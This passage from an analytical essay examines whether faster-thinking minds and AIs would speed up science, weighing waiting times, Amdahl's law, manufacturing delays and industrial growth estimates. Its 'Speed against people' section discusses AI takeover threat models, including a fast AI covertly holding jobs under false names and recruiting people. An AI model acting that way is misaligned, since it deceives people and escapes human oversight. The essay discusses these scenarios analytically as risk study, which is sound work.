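The gain also depends on whose mind is sped up. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a typical human mind, which is a low standard for research. A typical person would produce nothing in a year of work on quantum gravity, so a copy running 365 times faster would produce nothing in a day. The copy could first study for twenty years, which would take under three weeks at that speed, but many people would never become good physicists even with twenty years of study. Anyone who predicts fast science from fast minds has to start with a copy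 of a good scientist.

In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant distinguished making a system faster from making it better. A system that gets 10% faster finishes every task sooner by the same proportion, while one that gets better can suddenly do some tasks that were out of reach. His example was the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. If a program always gets within 20% of the best answer, a faster computer will produce the same answer sooner, but getting within 15% takes a better program.

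However, speed can sometimes substitute for quality. Bostrom points out in a note that people can in principle solve any problem a computer can, because they can carry out its steps by hand. A fast enough person would then need no extra quality. Another participant objected that somebody has to find the right steps first. A monkey with an unimaginably fast computer might know it wants unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea how to use the computer to get them.

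Speed also helps a good deal in reducing mistakes. Someone who gets one step in twenty wrong could do every step three times and go with the majority. If the slips are independent, her error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, for three times the work. With five repetitions it falls to about 0.1%. A mind a thousand times faster has ample time for this. But the method reduces only random slips. If she holds a false belief about chemistry, she will make the same mistake all five times.

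Working memory shows how much extra speed a mind could need to think better. People can keep only four or five items in mind at once, and a participant in the same discussion suspected that the work of matching the items against one another explains this limit. Going from five items to nine takes about three times as much work if the brain compares every pair, and about 3,000 times as much if it tries every possible ordering. A mind running thousands of times faster than a person could do either and still think at a human pace. But somebody would have to redesign it to use the extra speed this way, and it would no longer be a faster mind of the same quality.

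### One fast person and ten ordinary people

Grace thinks that one person running at ten times normal speed can do at least as well as ten ordinary people at almost anything, even when the job is easy to divide.

Suppose that a proof has twenty steps, each of which takes an ordinary mathematician a month. If every step depends on the one before, she needs twenty months. Ten ordinary mathematicians need about as long, though they can help each other with the hard parts. The fast mathematician needs two months. If the steps are independent, the ten colleagues can take two each and also finish in two months. On these assumptions, the group is never faster than the fast mathematician.

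Grace allows an exception for groups whose members know different things. A fast person can make up some of this difference by studying. At ten times normal speed, she would finish a five-year doctorate in six months. One of Grace's readers imagined that if everyone thought that fast, project leaders would master several professions and do much of their specialists' work themselves. Acquiring other people's temperaments seems harder. A sceptical colleague is useful because he doubts things she would never think to doubt, and she would have trouble replacing him by studying.

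Groups of researchers have problems that might make a single faster mind look even better by comparison. Another reader of *Superintelligence 5* claimed that the number of significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so in his view total output had hardly changed. He based this on four lists of important advances but had not published the analysis. His explanation was that scientists can read only a limited number of papers in their field and tend to read the ones that others already cite, so most additional work has no effect.

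If he is right, a fast mind would be worth far more than the same amount of thinking spread over many new scientists, because those scientists would have to compete for one another's attention. Other readers thought earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. One of these readers had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a surface, attaching a few wires and measuring it at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two large, perfectly clean sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, placing the wires in exact positions, and then destroying the surface underneath.

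If that explanation is right, a fast mind would run out of easy problems sooner than anybody else. The discussion did not settle the matter because, as one participant admitted, the slowdown fits both explanations. But the graphene researcher asked those who blame organisation alone whether science would keep its current pace if we cut the number of scientists to its 1700s level. He doubted it very much, and so would most people.

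### Vinge's dog

In 1993, Vinge illustrated the doubt about quality by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still have no human insight.

The obvious reply to the dog example is that the serial-speedup argument starts with a human-level mind. Dogs do not write anything down or build on what earlier dogs worked out, so the dog's thousandth year would begin more or less where its tenth did. People do both, and our ancestors, with brains much like ours, went from stone tools to spacecraft. This suggests that minds of ordinary human quality can achieve a great deal if they have enough time.

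A problem with this evidence is that it describes progress made by the whole species, not by any one person. Bostrom argues that people owe much of their advantage over other animals to the design of their brains, and he cites the skills of hunter-gatherer bands isolated from any vast civilisation. Grace is not convinced. Even an isolated band inherits what many earlier generations learned, so its skills do not show what one brain could achieve by itself. If much of the human advantage lies in learning from others, a fast mind will lose some of it once it has read everything useful that other people have written. After that, it can learn only from its own discoveries, unless there are other minds as fast as it is.

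Vinge added that a dog's mind might do something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The dog example shows that speed multiplies what a mind can already do, so it doesn't help with tasks on which that mind can make no progress. A competent physicist can obviously make progress on most of physics. We don't know whether the same physicist would make slow progress toward the few insights that transform a field, in which case a thousand years might be enough, or none at all.

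### A year in a closed room

Even if the mind is good enough and the problem is solvable, the conditions of work could still spoil the result, as Gwern Branwen shows in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber, which fighters in the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* use for training, holds two people. Its door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so the people inside live 365 times as fast as everyone else. Gwern asks what real people would do with one and finds surprisingly little.

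The occupants age a year for every day that passes outside. They can't leave early, send a message or receive anything, and they have only the food, medicine and equipment they carried in. Gwern compares this to a prison stricter than any real one. Someone could come out a few weeks later with a dozen doctorates, but she would have spent the best years of her life in a cell. She could have studied for as many years outside, in much greater comfort.

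A missing fact that an email could have supplied, or a broken hard drive, might hold up a research project for the rest of the year. A scientist working alone would have nobody to tell her that her approach was crazy, or that another field had solved the problem decades ago. Gwern thinks a researcher can easily waste a month this way, and therefore a year. Taking colleagues along would help, but a closed group can also talk itself into a mistake. He expects the chamber to suit a few self-contained jobs where a head start is worth millions, such as fixing a backlog of software bugs or searching stored market data for trading strategies.

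A computer emulation has the same speedup without most of the misery. It does not age, so it could complete twelve five-year doctorates in a row, which would take sixty days of calendar time. It does not need food or a doctor, and it draws on the outside world's power stations and chip factories. It can also read the internet. If a page takes a second to load, the emulation waits about six minutes, which is tedious but much better than waiting for the chamber door to open. Meanwhile, it can work on something else or slow itself down to normal speed. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss fast minds as "brains in a box" are picturing the chamber and overlooking these differences.

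He is right about most of them, but the emulation would still face some of the chamber's limits. At 365 times human speed, it would wait a subjective year for a part sent by next-day delivery, just as the chamber's occupants would. A ten-minute talk with a human colleague would last two and a half subjective days. For criticism and company, the emulation would need other minds running at its speed. Gwern points out that low overheads would allow many more of these than the chamber's two occupants, although copies of one person would share that person's blind spots.

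The chamber is better than an emulation in one respect, because everything inside it speeds up along with the people. Wine ages by a year every day, and a manufacturer could find out in under 28 years whether a clock would still work after 10,000. An emulation's wine and cell cultures still age at the normal rate.

Gwern's comparison also works best at the speed he chose. As the speedup rises, the outside world becomes harder to use, and a very fast emulation is in practice almost as isolated as someone in the chamber. At a million times human speed, next-day delivery takes about 2,700 subjective years. Even ordinary computers, which seem instantaneous to us, become slow:

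| Speedup factor | A 3-gigahertz processor seems to run at | A one-second page load seems to take | A one-hour computation seems to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 8.2 megahertz | 6 minutes | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 300 kilohertz | 2.8 hours | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 3 kilohertz | 12 days | 114 years |

ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, ran at 100 kilohertz in the 1940s. To the fastest mind in the table, a modern processor would seem to run at less than a thirtieth of that speed, although it does much more per cycle. The mind would still use the processor for long multiplication, but it would hesitate to start a simulation that would feel longer than a human life to it, and it would probably prefer problems it could solve in its head.

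### What language models gain from thinking longer

Language models allow a fairly direct test of the returns premise, because their operators can change how long a model reasons without changing its weights. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Each doubling of the amount of thinking raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

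In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The model then often rechecked its work and corrected an error. Its score on thirty competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems. Further extensions stopped helping, and a model kept from finishing too many times could end up repeating itself, much as Vinge expected of a fixed mind after a few thousand years.

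More thinking can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which this happened. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details, and the Claude models of the time became more distracted by those details the longer they reasoned. The researchers chose tasks that would reveal failures, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. Newer models are also far more capable than those tested in either paper and can reason usefully for much longer.

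A steady gain with each doubling has a simple explanation. Suppose that, of a hundred problems, ten would each take a model 1 to 10 hours of thought to solve, another ten would take 10 to 100 hours, and another ten would take 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in thinking time per problem then adds ten solutions. The gain stops when only problems the model can never solve are left.

This does less damage to the returns premise than it seems to, because a mind that is a thousand times faster does not have to spend all its extra time on one problem. It could work on a thousand problems for as long as it used to spend on one, and its output would grow a thousandfold if there were that many problems of similar difficulty worth solving. Checking software or published proofs for errors might offer that many. A programme with one goal, such as a theory of quantum gravity, does not, so a thousandfold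 speedup there brings only the gains of about ten doublings of working time.

Competition problems also have answers that are easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

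Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when they judge work on their own subject. The result still gives some reason to doubt the returns premise, because more speed would not have fixed what the agents got wrong. If they lacked judgement about which findings mattered, a version a hundred times faster would have produced the same rejected work in a hundredth of the time. It could have made a hundred attempts in the original time, but someone would have had to read them all to find any good ones.

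OpenAI is more positive about its own systems, and announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. If a six-hour task needs twenty minutes of a person's attention, no model can finish it more than 18 times faster, and the gain is smaller if the person isn't available right away. Models might stop needing help as they improve, but that would be a gain in quality rather than speed.

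### Speed against people

In a contest, a fast mind only has to act before its opponent does. It doesn't have to discover anything, so many of the doubts about research no longer apply. In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom's emulation watches a teacup fall and sees the owner's alarm spread slowly through his brain and out to his limbs, until his body has taken on the posture of "a frozen oops". People need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, which is more than half an hour for a mind running at ten thousand times human speed.

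Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of AI, used this picture to persuade people. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022), he explains that people often ask him for one story of how AI could destroy humanity, then think of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stop worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion video of people at a railway station and asking them to imagine machines that think ten million times faster than we do. To such machines, he says, people would be nearly as still as plants. He had tried the comparison on about thirty people, half of them with the video, and found that those who watched it came up with more ideas of their own about what could go wrong. This informal trial, run by someone who wanted to persuade, measured how people responded to the argument, not whether the argument is right.

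Several readers objected to the figure of ten million, for much the same reasons that apply to any estimate based on transistor speeds. But Critch's argument hardly depends on that figure, because the people on the platform already look almost like a photograph at a much smaller slowdown. One reader noted that the camera filmed at 1,300 frames a second and the video played at 50, which would slow the scene by a factor of only 26. By the earlier estimates of the speed of human thought, the fastest large models of 2026 exceed that factor in writing speed, though not in reaction speed.

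In 2008, Yudkowsky took up a more serious objection, that a fast mind may still have to act through slow machines. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone that flew a hundred times faster would need 10,000 times as much. It would also have a hundredth of the time to gain that energy, so it would need a million times the power. Existing drones would fall apart long before reaching that speed. Software that took over a drone could fire without waiting for a human operator's permission, but it would still have to wait for the drone to move.

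Communication delays also limit a faster mind. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is equivalent to 11 minutes for a mind at ten thousand times human speed and more than 18 hours at a million. A machine whose plan depends on people also has to wait for them to listen, decide and act. One of Critch's critics wanted supporters of the argument to name a kind of attack that a machine could carry out because of its speed but people could not.

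The best answer in the discussion below *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* was that a fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention, though each conversation would take as long as usual. At ten thousand times human speed, it would have more than eight subjective hours to consider its reply for every three-second sentence it heard. If it divided its time among a thousand callers, it would still think ten times as fast as each of them. It could look things up before every answer, hold a thousand paid jobs under different names, and hire people to do physical work.

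This answer addresses the objection about waiting for people better than the demand for a decisive attack. Organising a revolt or building a network of companies takes months, which gives other people time to notice. The critic who asked for an example agreed that the ability would be a large advantage but thought the story still relied too much on human cooperation. He also worried that the video would make people forget how slowly physical processes run and how often a plan that is 95% right fails.

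Another reader replied with a comparison to a war in which one side can act on only four days a year, which is roughly the slower side's position after a hundredfold speedup. Even with perfectly secret plans, that side would be in a terrible position. The comparison is fair for planning, coding and negotiation, but it exaggerates the advantage in anything that involves moving troops, because the faster side's lorries would take just as long to arrive.

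The delays give each side a reason to remove people from its own decisions. Gwern makes this point about businesses in a note to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. If a person and a software tool do a job together and the tool keeps getting faster, the person's share of the time approaches 100%, and a rival who replaces the person with something even slightly quicker wins. High-frequency trading firms have already done this. As Gwern recalls, nobody was in the loop when trading software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

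## Experiments and manufacturing that take calendar time

Cells take time to grow and factories take time to make things, even when no people are involved. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based a well-known objection on such delays in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium.

Kelly imagines that somebody recognises a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He contrasts this with a scenario he quotes from believers in the singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive by courier within two days and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

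Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. His main counterexamples are curing cancer and extending life. He argues that a superintelligence that had read the entire scientific literature would still not know how cells age, because nobody has the necessary data. The experiments needed to collect it take years, months or at least days, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

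He also considers the reply that a fast mind could experiment on simulated cells. He agrees that people will one day simulate a cell and run the simulation much faster than a real cell. But somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, and that check can't go faster than the cells do.

Kelly conflates how far a mind can get on existing data with how long it has to wait for new data. In another post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly says that intelligence also cannot replace experience and creativity, which is closer to a doubt about the returns to intelligence.

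His conclusion is milder than his tone. He has no doubt that a very intelligent AI would accelerate science, and he hopes it will do so significantly. He denies only that discoveries would follow within the first minute, hour, day or year. He does not estimate the speedup, which would be far larger if the waits lasted a few days rather than several years.

### What waiting does to the speedup

Amdahl's law works equally well for a job that consists partly of waiting. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the same formula gives the speedup of the whole project:

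1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | 365 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 268 | 909 | 999 |

If a tenth of the work is waiting, a mind that runs a million times faster than a person finishes the project only about 2% sooner than one that runs 365 times faster. A tenfold speedup already achieves more than half of the possible gain. The dispute about the speeds of transistors and neurons therefore matters little for laboratory science, except where waiting is a very small part of the work.

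A year's research can fit into a day only if the year includes less than 24 hours of waiting, which means thinking must take up more than 99.7% of the time. Pure mathematics easily meets this condition. But suppose a two-year project in cell biology includes four rounds of experiments, each with a three-week wait while the cells grow. The waits total 12 weeks, so the project could become at most 8.7 times faster. Even this assumes that faster thinking could speed up all the other work, including manual tasks such as pipetting.

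When each experiment depends on the results of the one before, the series also takes a minimum amount of calendar time. If a programme needs ten rounds in a row and each round takes a day, it takes at least ten days. If each round is a six-month animal study, it takes at least five years, however much other research the laboratory completes in the meantime.

### Making experiments faster or fewer

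Drexler had already answered this objection in *Engines of Creation*, arguing that exact manufacturing would make many experiments unnecessary and that small apparatus would speed up the rest. Engineers today test a great deal because they don't know exactly what they have made. Castings from the same mould contain different flaws, for example, so engineers have to break a few to find out how strong they are. If a machine put every atom where the design called for it, calculations could replace many of these tests.

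Small machines are fast because their parts travel such short distances. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's later design for a molecular factory, which uses the kind of fast manipulators that Yudkowsky cited. The manipulators make small blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on. Drexler says that if each part of a car consisted of a thousand smaller parts, building the car from molecules would take only ten levels of assembly. The arithmetic is about right, since ten levels allow for 10<sup>30</sup> pieces and a one-tonne car contains roughly 10<sup>28</sup> atoms. The factory in his 1992 design would take about an hour to make a one-kilogram product.

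The time saved by shrinking an experiment depends on the physics. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall the tower's 56 metres. The grain would take 3.4 milliseconds to fall a millionth of that distance, so shrinking the distance a millionfold makes the experiment only a thousand times faster. Shrinking saves more time in experiments that depend on diffusion, because the time a chemical takes to spread across a container grows with the square of the distance. Making the container a tenth as wide cuts that time by a factor of a hundred.

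A living cell gains almost nothing from this, because it is already tiny and its own chemistry determines how long it takes to divide. Drexler's reply therefore works much better for mechanics, materials and some chemistry than for Kelly's main examples. It also depends on machines that do not exist. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* still discusses what would happen with atomically precise manufacturing "if it were invented". The review estimates that, if Drexler's calculations are right, the technology would make products about ten times faster than traditional manufacturing. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the speedups people claim for thought.

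*Think Twice* proposes four ways around the delays: running each experiment faster, getting more out of each one, running many at once, and choosing better ones. As an example of the third, it cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. Running a hundred million tests simultaneously would take about 65,000 machines.

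Suppose a researcher is looking for the one useful compound among a thousand, and each test takes three weeks. Testing the compounds one after another could take more than 57 years. If she can mix compounds without spoiling the test, she can test half of them together, keep whichever half contains the useful one, and repeat. That takes ten rounds, or 30 weeks. If a machine can test all thousand separately at the same time, the search takes three weeks. Clever choices and parallel tests can therefore remove nearly all of the 57 years, but the search still takes at least as long as one test.

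The search is also unusually easy to divide, because all thousand candidates are known at the start. A researcher who uses each result to decide what to make next cannot run the later tests early. She could prepare for every possible result, but if each test has ten possible outcomes, preparing for every sequence of six results means a million lines of work.

*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that people can speed up experimental research. It credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. It describes the figure as subjective, and several of these technologies were already well under way by 1939. If the estimate is roughly right, a great deal of money, many more scientists and a strong motive can make physical research several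 times faster. Fast minds could also have the advantages of copying, patience and instant communication, but the wartime example doesn't support a speedup of hundreds of times.

Kelly and his critic disagree less about simulation than they appear to. *Think Twice* concedes that somebody has to test a model with physical experiments, but argues that fast minds could then run the verified parts at their own speed. Engineers design large bridges this way, by calculating from physical laws that other people tested long ago.

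How much time simulation saves therefore depends on how many general rules a field has. Aircraft designers can use the same equations for many wings, but nobody has comparable equations for an ageing human body. A model that predicts a drug's effects after thirty years is hard to check in less than thirty years, except against existing records. *Think Twice* also suggests chemical networks that would imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. These might help screen ideas, but biologists would still have to confirm that real cells respond the same way.

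At several points the essay relies on a weaker argument, that people cannot know the limits of a superior intelligence any more than a squirrel could know the limits of people. Not knowing those limits gives no more reason to expect a cure for ageing in a week than in a century. The argument also doesn't weaken Kelly's basic point, because people are vastly more intelligent than squirrels and still have to wait for a squirrel to grow up.

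### Changing the work to suit cheap thought

Amdahl's formula assumes that a faster mind would follow the same plan as a slower one. But how long a project spends waiting depends partly on how long thinking takes. A biologist who could either think for a year about which of two experiments to run or spend three weeks running both should run both. If the year's thought took an hour, she should probably think first.

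Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and has ten rounds of experiments. In each round, the researcher thinks for seven weeks and then waits three weeks for the experiment. The waits total 30 weeks, so by Amdahl's law, faster thinking can make the project at most 3.3 times faster if she still runs all ten rounds. Now suppose she thinks a thousand times faster and puts a hundred times as much thought into each round, or more than thirteen subjective years per round. If the extra planning lets her skip half the rounds, the project takes 15 weeks of waiting and 3.5 weeks of thinking, for a total of 18.5 weeks, which is 5.4 times faster than the original.

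She has exceeded the formula's limit by replacing experiments with thought. Whether thirteen years of planning would save five rounds depends on how much she could infer from what is already known. It might save more in a well-understood field, but in a field with poor data she might spend the thirteen years elaborating a mistaken theory that the next experiment would have ruled out in three weeks.

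*Think Twice* gives several historical cases in which a lack of thought seems to have delayed progress. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Lenses were widespread by about 1280, yet nobody saw cells through one until 1665. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC with some thirty interlocking gears, had no known equal in complexity for more than 1,400 years. If a faster thinker could have shortened delays like these, much of the calendar time in the history of technology was not physically necessary.

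The lenses are a weaker example than the balloons, because a useful microscope needs good glass and accurate grinding, which craftsmen improved through practice. A missing idea is also easy to recognise once somebody has had it. Even so, ancient people could have tested a small paper or cloth balloon over a fire in an afternoon, so slow experiments are unlikely to explain a delay of thousands of years.

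Faster thinking could also make waiting a larger part of research. A laboratory with a thousand good ideas and room for ten experiments would have a queue. Gustafson observed that people with more processors attempt bigger problems. Researchers with more thinking time would probably do the same, and some of their projects would include longer waits. They might also take on problems that people now avoid because the experiments take too long.

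### Amodei's estimate for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and analyse the results. He lists five things that could still hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he illustrates missing data with particle physics,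 where physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

He gives biology a fairly high speedup because he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for over half of the field's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it as a general editing tool. He notes that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also thinks most of the discoveries are independent of one another, so many AIs could pursue them at once.

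These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large gain, although he says himself that the factor of ten is a guess. CRISPR is one example of an important idea that came later than it might have, and it doesn't show that hundreds of others are waiting. A discovery such as a gene-editing tool also needs years of refinement before doctors can use it safely.

Amdahl's law roughly shows what Amodei's estimate requires. At a hundred times human speed, a mind could do biology ten times faster if thinking took up about 91% of the time. At ten times human speed, it could do so only if there were no waiting at all. The estimate therefore depends at least partly on running many projects in parallel and finding ways around slow experiments, both of which he expects. He suggests that AI could develop laboratory methods that replace animal studies, or improve how clinical trials work. He thinks the outside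 world would limit intelligence a lot at first and less over time.

Clinical trials are probably the hardest delay to remove. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of it, but thinks trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and measuring such a small effect takes a very large trial. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked three times as well would need about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

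A better drug does not shorten every trial, however. If doctors want to know whether patients are still healthy after five years, they have to wait five years. Amodei recognises that the wait is especially difficult for drugs against ageing, which takes decades, and hopes for animal models, cell models or simulations that predict the long-term effects in people.

He also addresses why the gain should not be a hundredfold. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold. His reason is that experiments and equipment have a minimum delay and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times. If that takes four or five years, no amount of intelligence will deliver the results in one. Over ten years, though, a great many programmes could run in parallel and finish.

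One reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume a decade of AIs only slightly smarter than the best people. If AIs became radically smarter, they might find ways around delays that he treats as fixed. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but with less effect than one might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Present evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. A smarter AI could plausibly need fewer rounds of experiments, but it is much harder to see how it could shorten each round in a living animal.

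Even Amodei's tenfold speedup would turn a year of biology research into about five weeks and a decade into a year. That would change medicine enormously, but it is far less than compressing years of research into days.

### Fast minds that design faster computers

Manufacturing delays matter just as much to the speed explosion, in which fast minds design faster computers and then move onto them. The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*, which his *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999) dates to early 1996. Chalmers discussed the same idea in 2010.

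It starts from the assumption that people double the speed of computers every two years. Once AIs do the research at human speed, the first doubling takes them two years as well. They then run twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) years have passed. After twenty doublings, the AIs are about a million times faster and two minutes of the four years are left. The infinitely many remaining doublings would all have to happen in those two minutes.

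The series drew objections almost at once on a mailing list for transhumanists. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power doubled steadily. He expected a jump as parallel machines became common, then a halt when chip-making reached its physical limits, and a long wait for nanotechnology. He also complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Thirty years later, the time needed to read a model's weights from memory is one of the main limits on its speed.

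Yudkowsky (1998) said he meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He still considered the projection pessimistic in one way, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of the minds.

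The series also assumes that designing a computer is the same as having one. Suppose that each new generation takes a fixed time *F* to manufacture, however fast its designers think. The time for *n* doublings is then

4 × (1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) + *nF* years,

or about 4 + *nF* once there have been a few doublings. This has no finite limit, so the infinite run disappears. The doublings continue, but each one eventually takes about as long as the manufacturing.

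| Manufacturing time per generation | Time to become 1,000 times faster | Time to become 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 week | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | 4.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 months | 6.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 24 years |

An advanced factory now takes roughly three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience that wait as about 250 years. A chip generation that needed new machines or a new factory would take much longer than three months. But the table counts a little manufacturing time twice, because the original two-year doubling time already includes some. If manufacturing took up three months of each human doubling, the design work would take 3.5 years in total instead of four.

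Even with a delay of three months per generation, computers would become a thousand times faster in six and a half years, far faster progress than any in the history of computing. Speed would no longer become infinite on a particular date, but fast designers could still improve computers quickly, provided every doubling was physically possible. Limits from heat and the speed of light would stop the process at a finite speed even without the delay.

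### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Fast minds might also improve the manufacturing. If *F* halved with every generation, infinitely many generations would again fit into a finite time, in theory. More plausibly, *F* would fall only to some minimum. Suppose that the first generation takes a year to make, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and none takes less than a week. Becoming a million times faster would then take about 6.2 years instead of 24. More than half of the manufacturing time would go on the first two generations, before the improvements had taken effect.

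Researchers at Forethought argue that the minimum calendar time could be very short. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider how fast an economy could grow if machines built more machines without human labour. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They also discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

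Part of the evidence on how fast machines could reproduce comes from living things, many of which can double their numbers in days. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected to treating biology as a limit on this speed, and compared it to assuming that no robot could ever outrun a cheetah. The objection is fair, because evolution does not find the best possible design. But an insect grows from food that is already close to the right chemistry, while a robot needs refined metals, motors and computer chips. Biology therefore proves that some physical systems can double in days, but not that a factory could.

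Another reader passed on David Manheim's criticism that the report underestimates how much AI could get out of human workers in the first phase. If the best workers are many times better than the average one, good instructions might raise output by more than a normal distribution of ability would suggest. That could shorten delays, at least those caused by poor organisation, before anyone had built many robots.

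*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more concrete estimate for the second phase. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, started from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Combined with figures on the equipment each industry owns, these tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of the same. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests its output.

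Binder estimates that an economy in which robots do all the work, using 2017 production methods, would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. Physical output now doubles every few decades, so growth would be perhaps thirty times faster. The main reason is that the economy could manufacture its own workers, which would make it worthwhile to reinvest far more of its output.

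Binder's figure of a yearly doubling assumes no new technology, so it is a baseline that new technology could improve on. It does not depend on how fast the AIs think. Machines running at human speed could achieve it if there were enough of them, and machines running a million times faster would get the same result with 2017 methods. Faster thinking would matter only if it led to better methods.

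Industrial growth would be slower at first, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation first doubles after about four years and doubles again about two years later, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

He does not think that a few jobs resistant to automation would matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. This limit is similar to the one Amdahl's law gives when 5% of the work can't be sped up. The calculation works for total output if people can change jobs easily, but higher total output does not shorten the time it takes to make a particular machine or building.

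Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time across all types of robot at about three years. But production of humanoid robots had been doubling every six months, and manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025.

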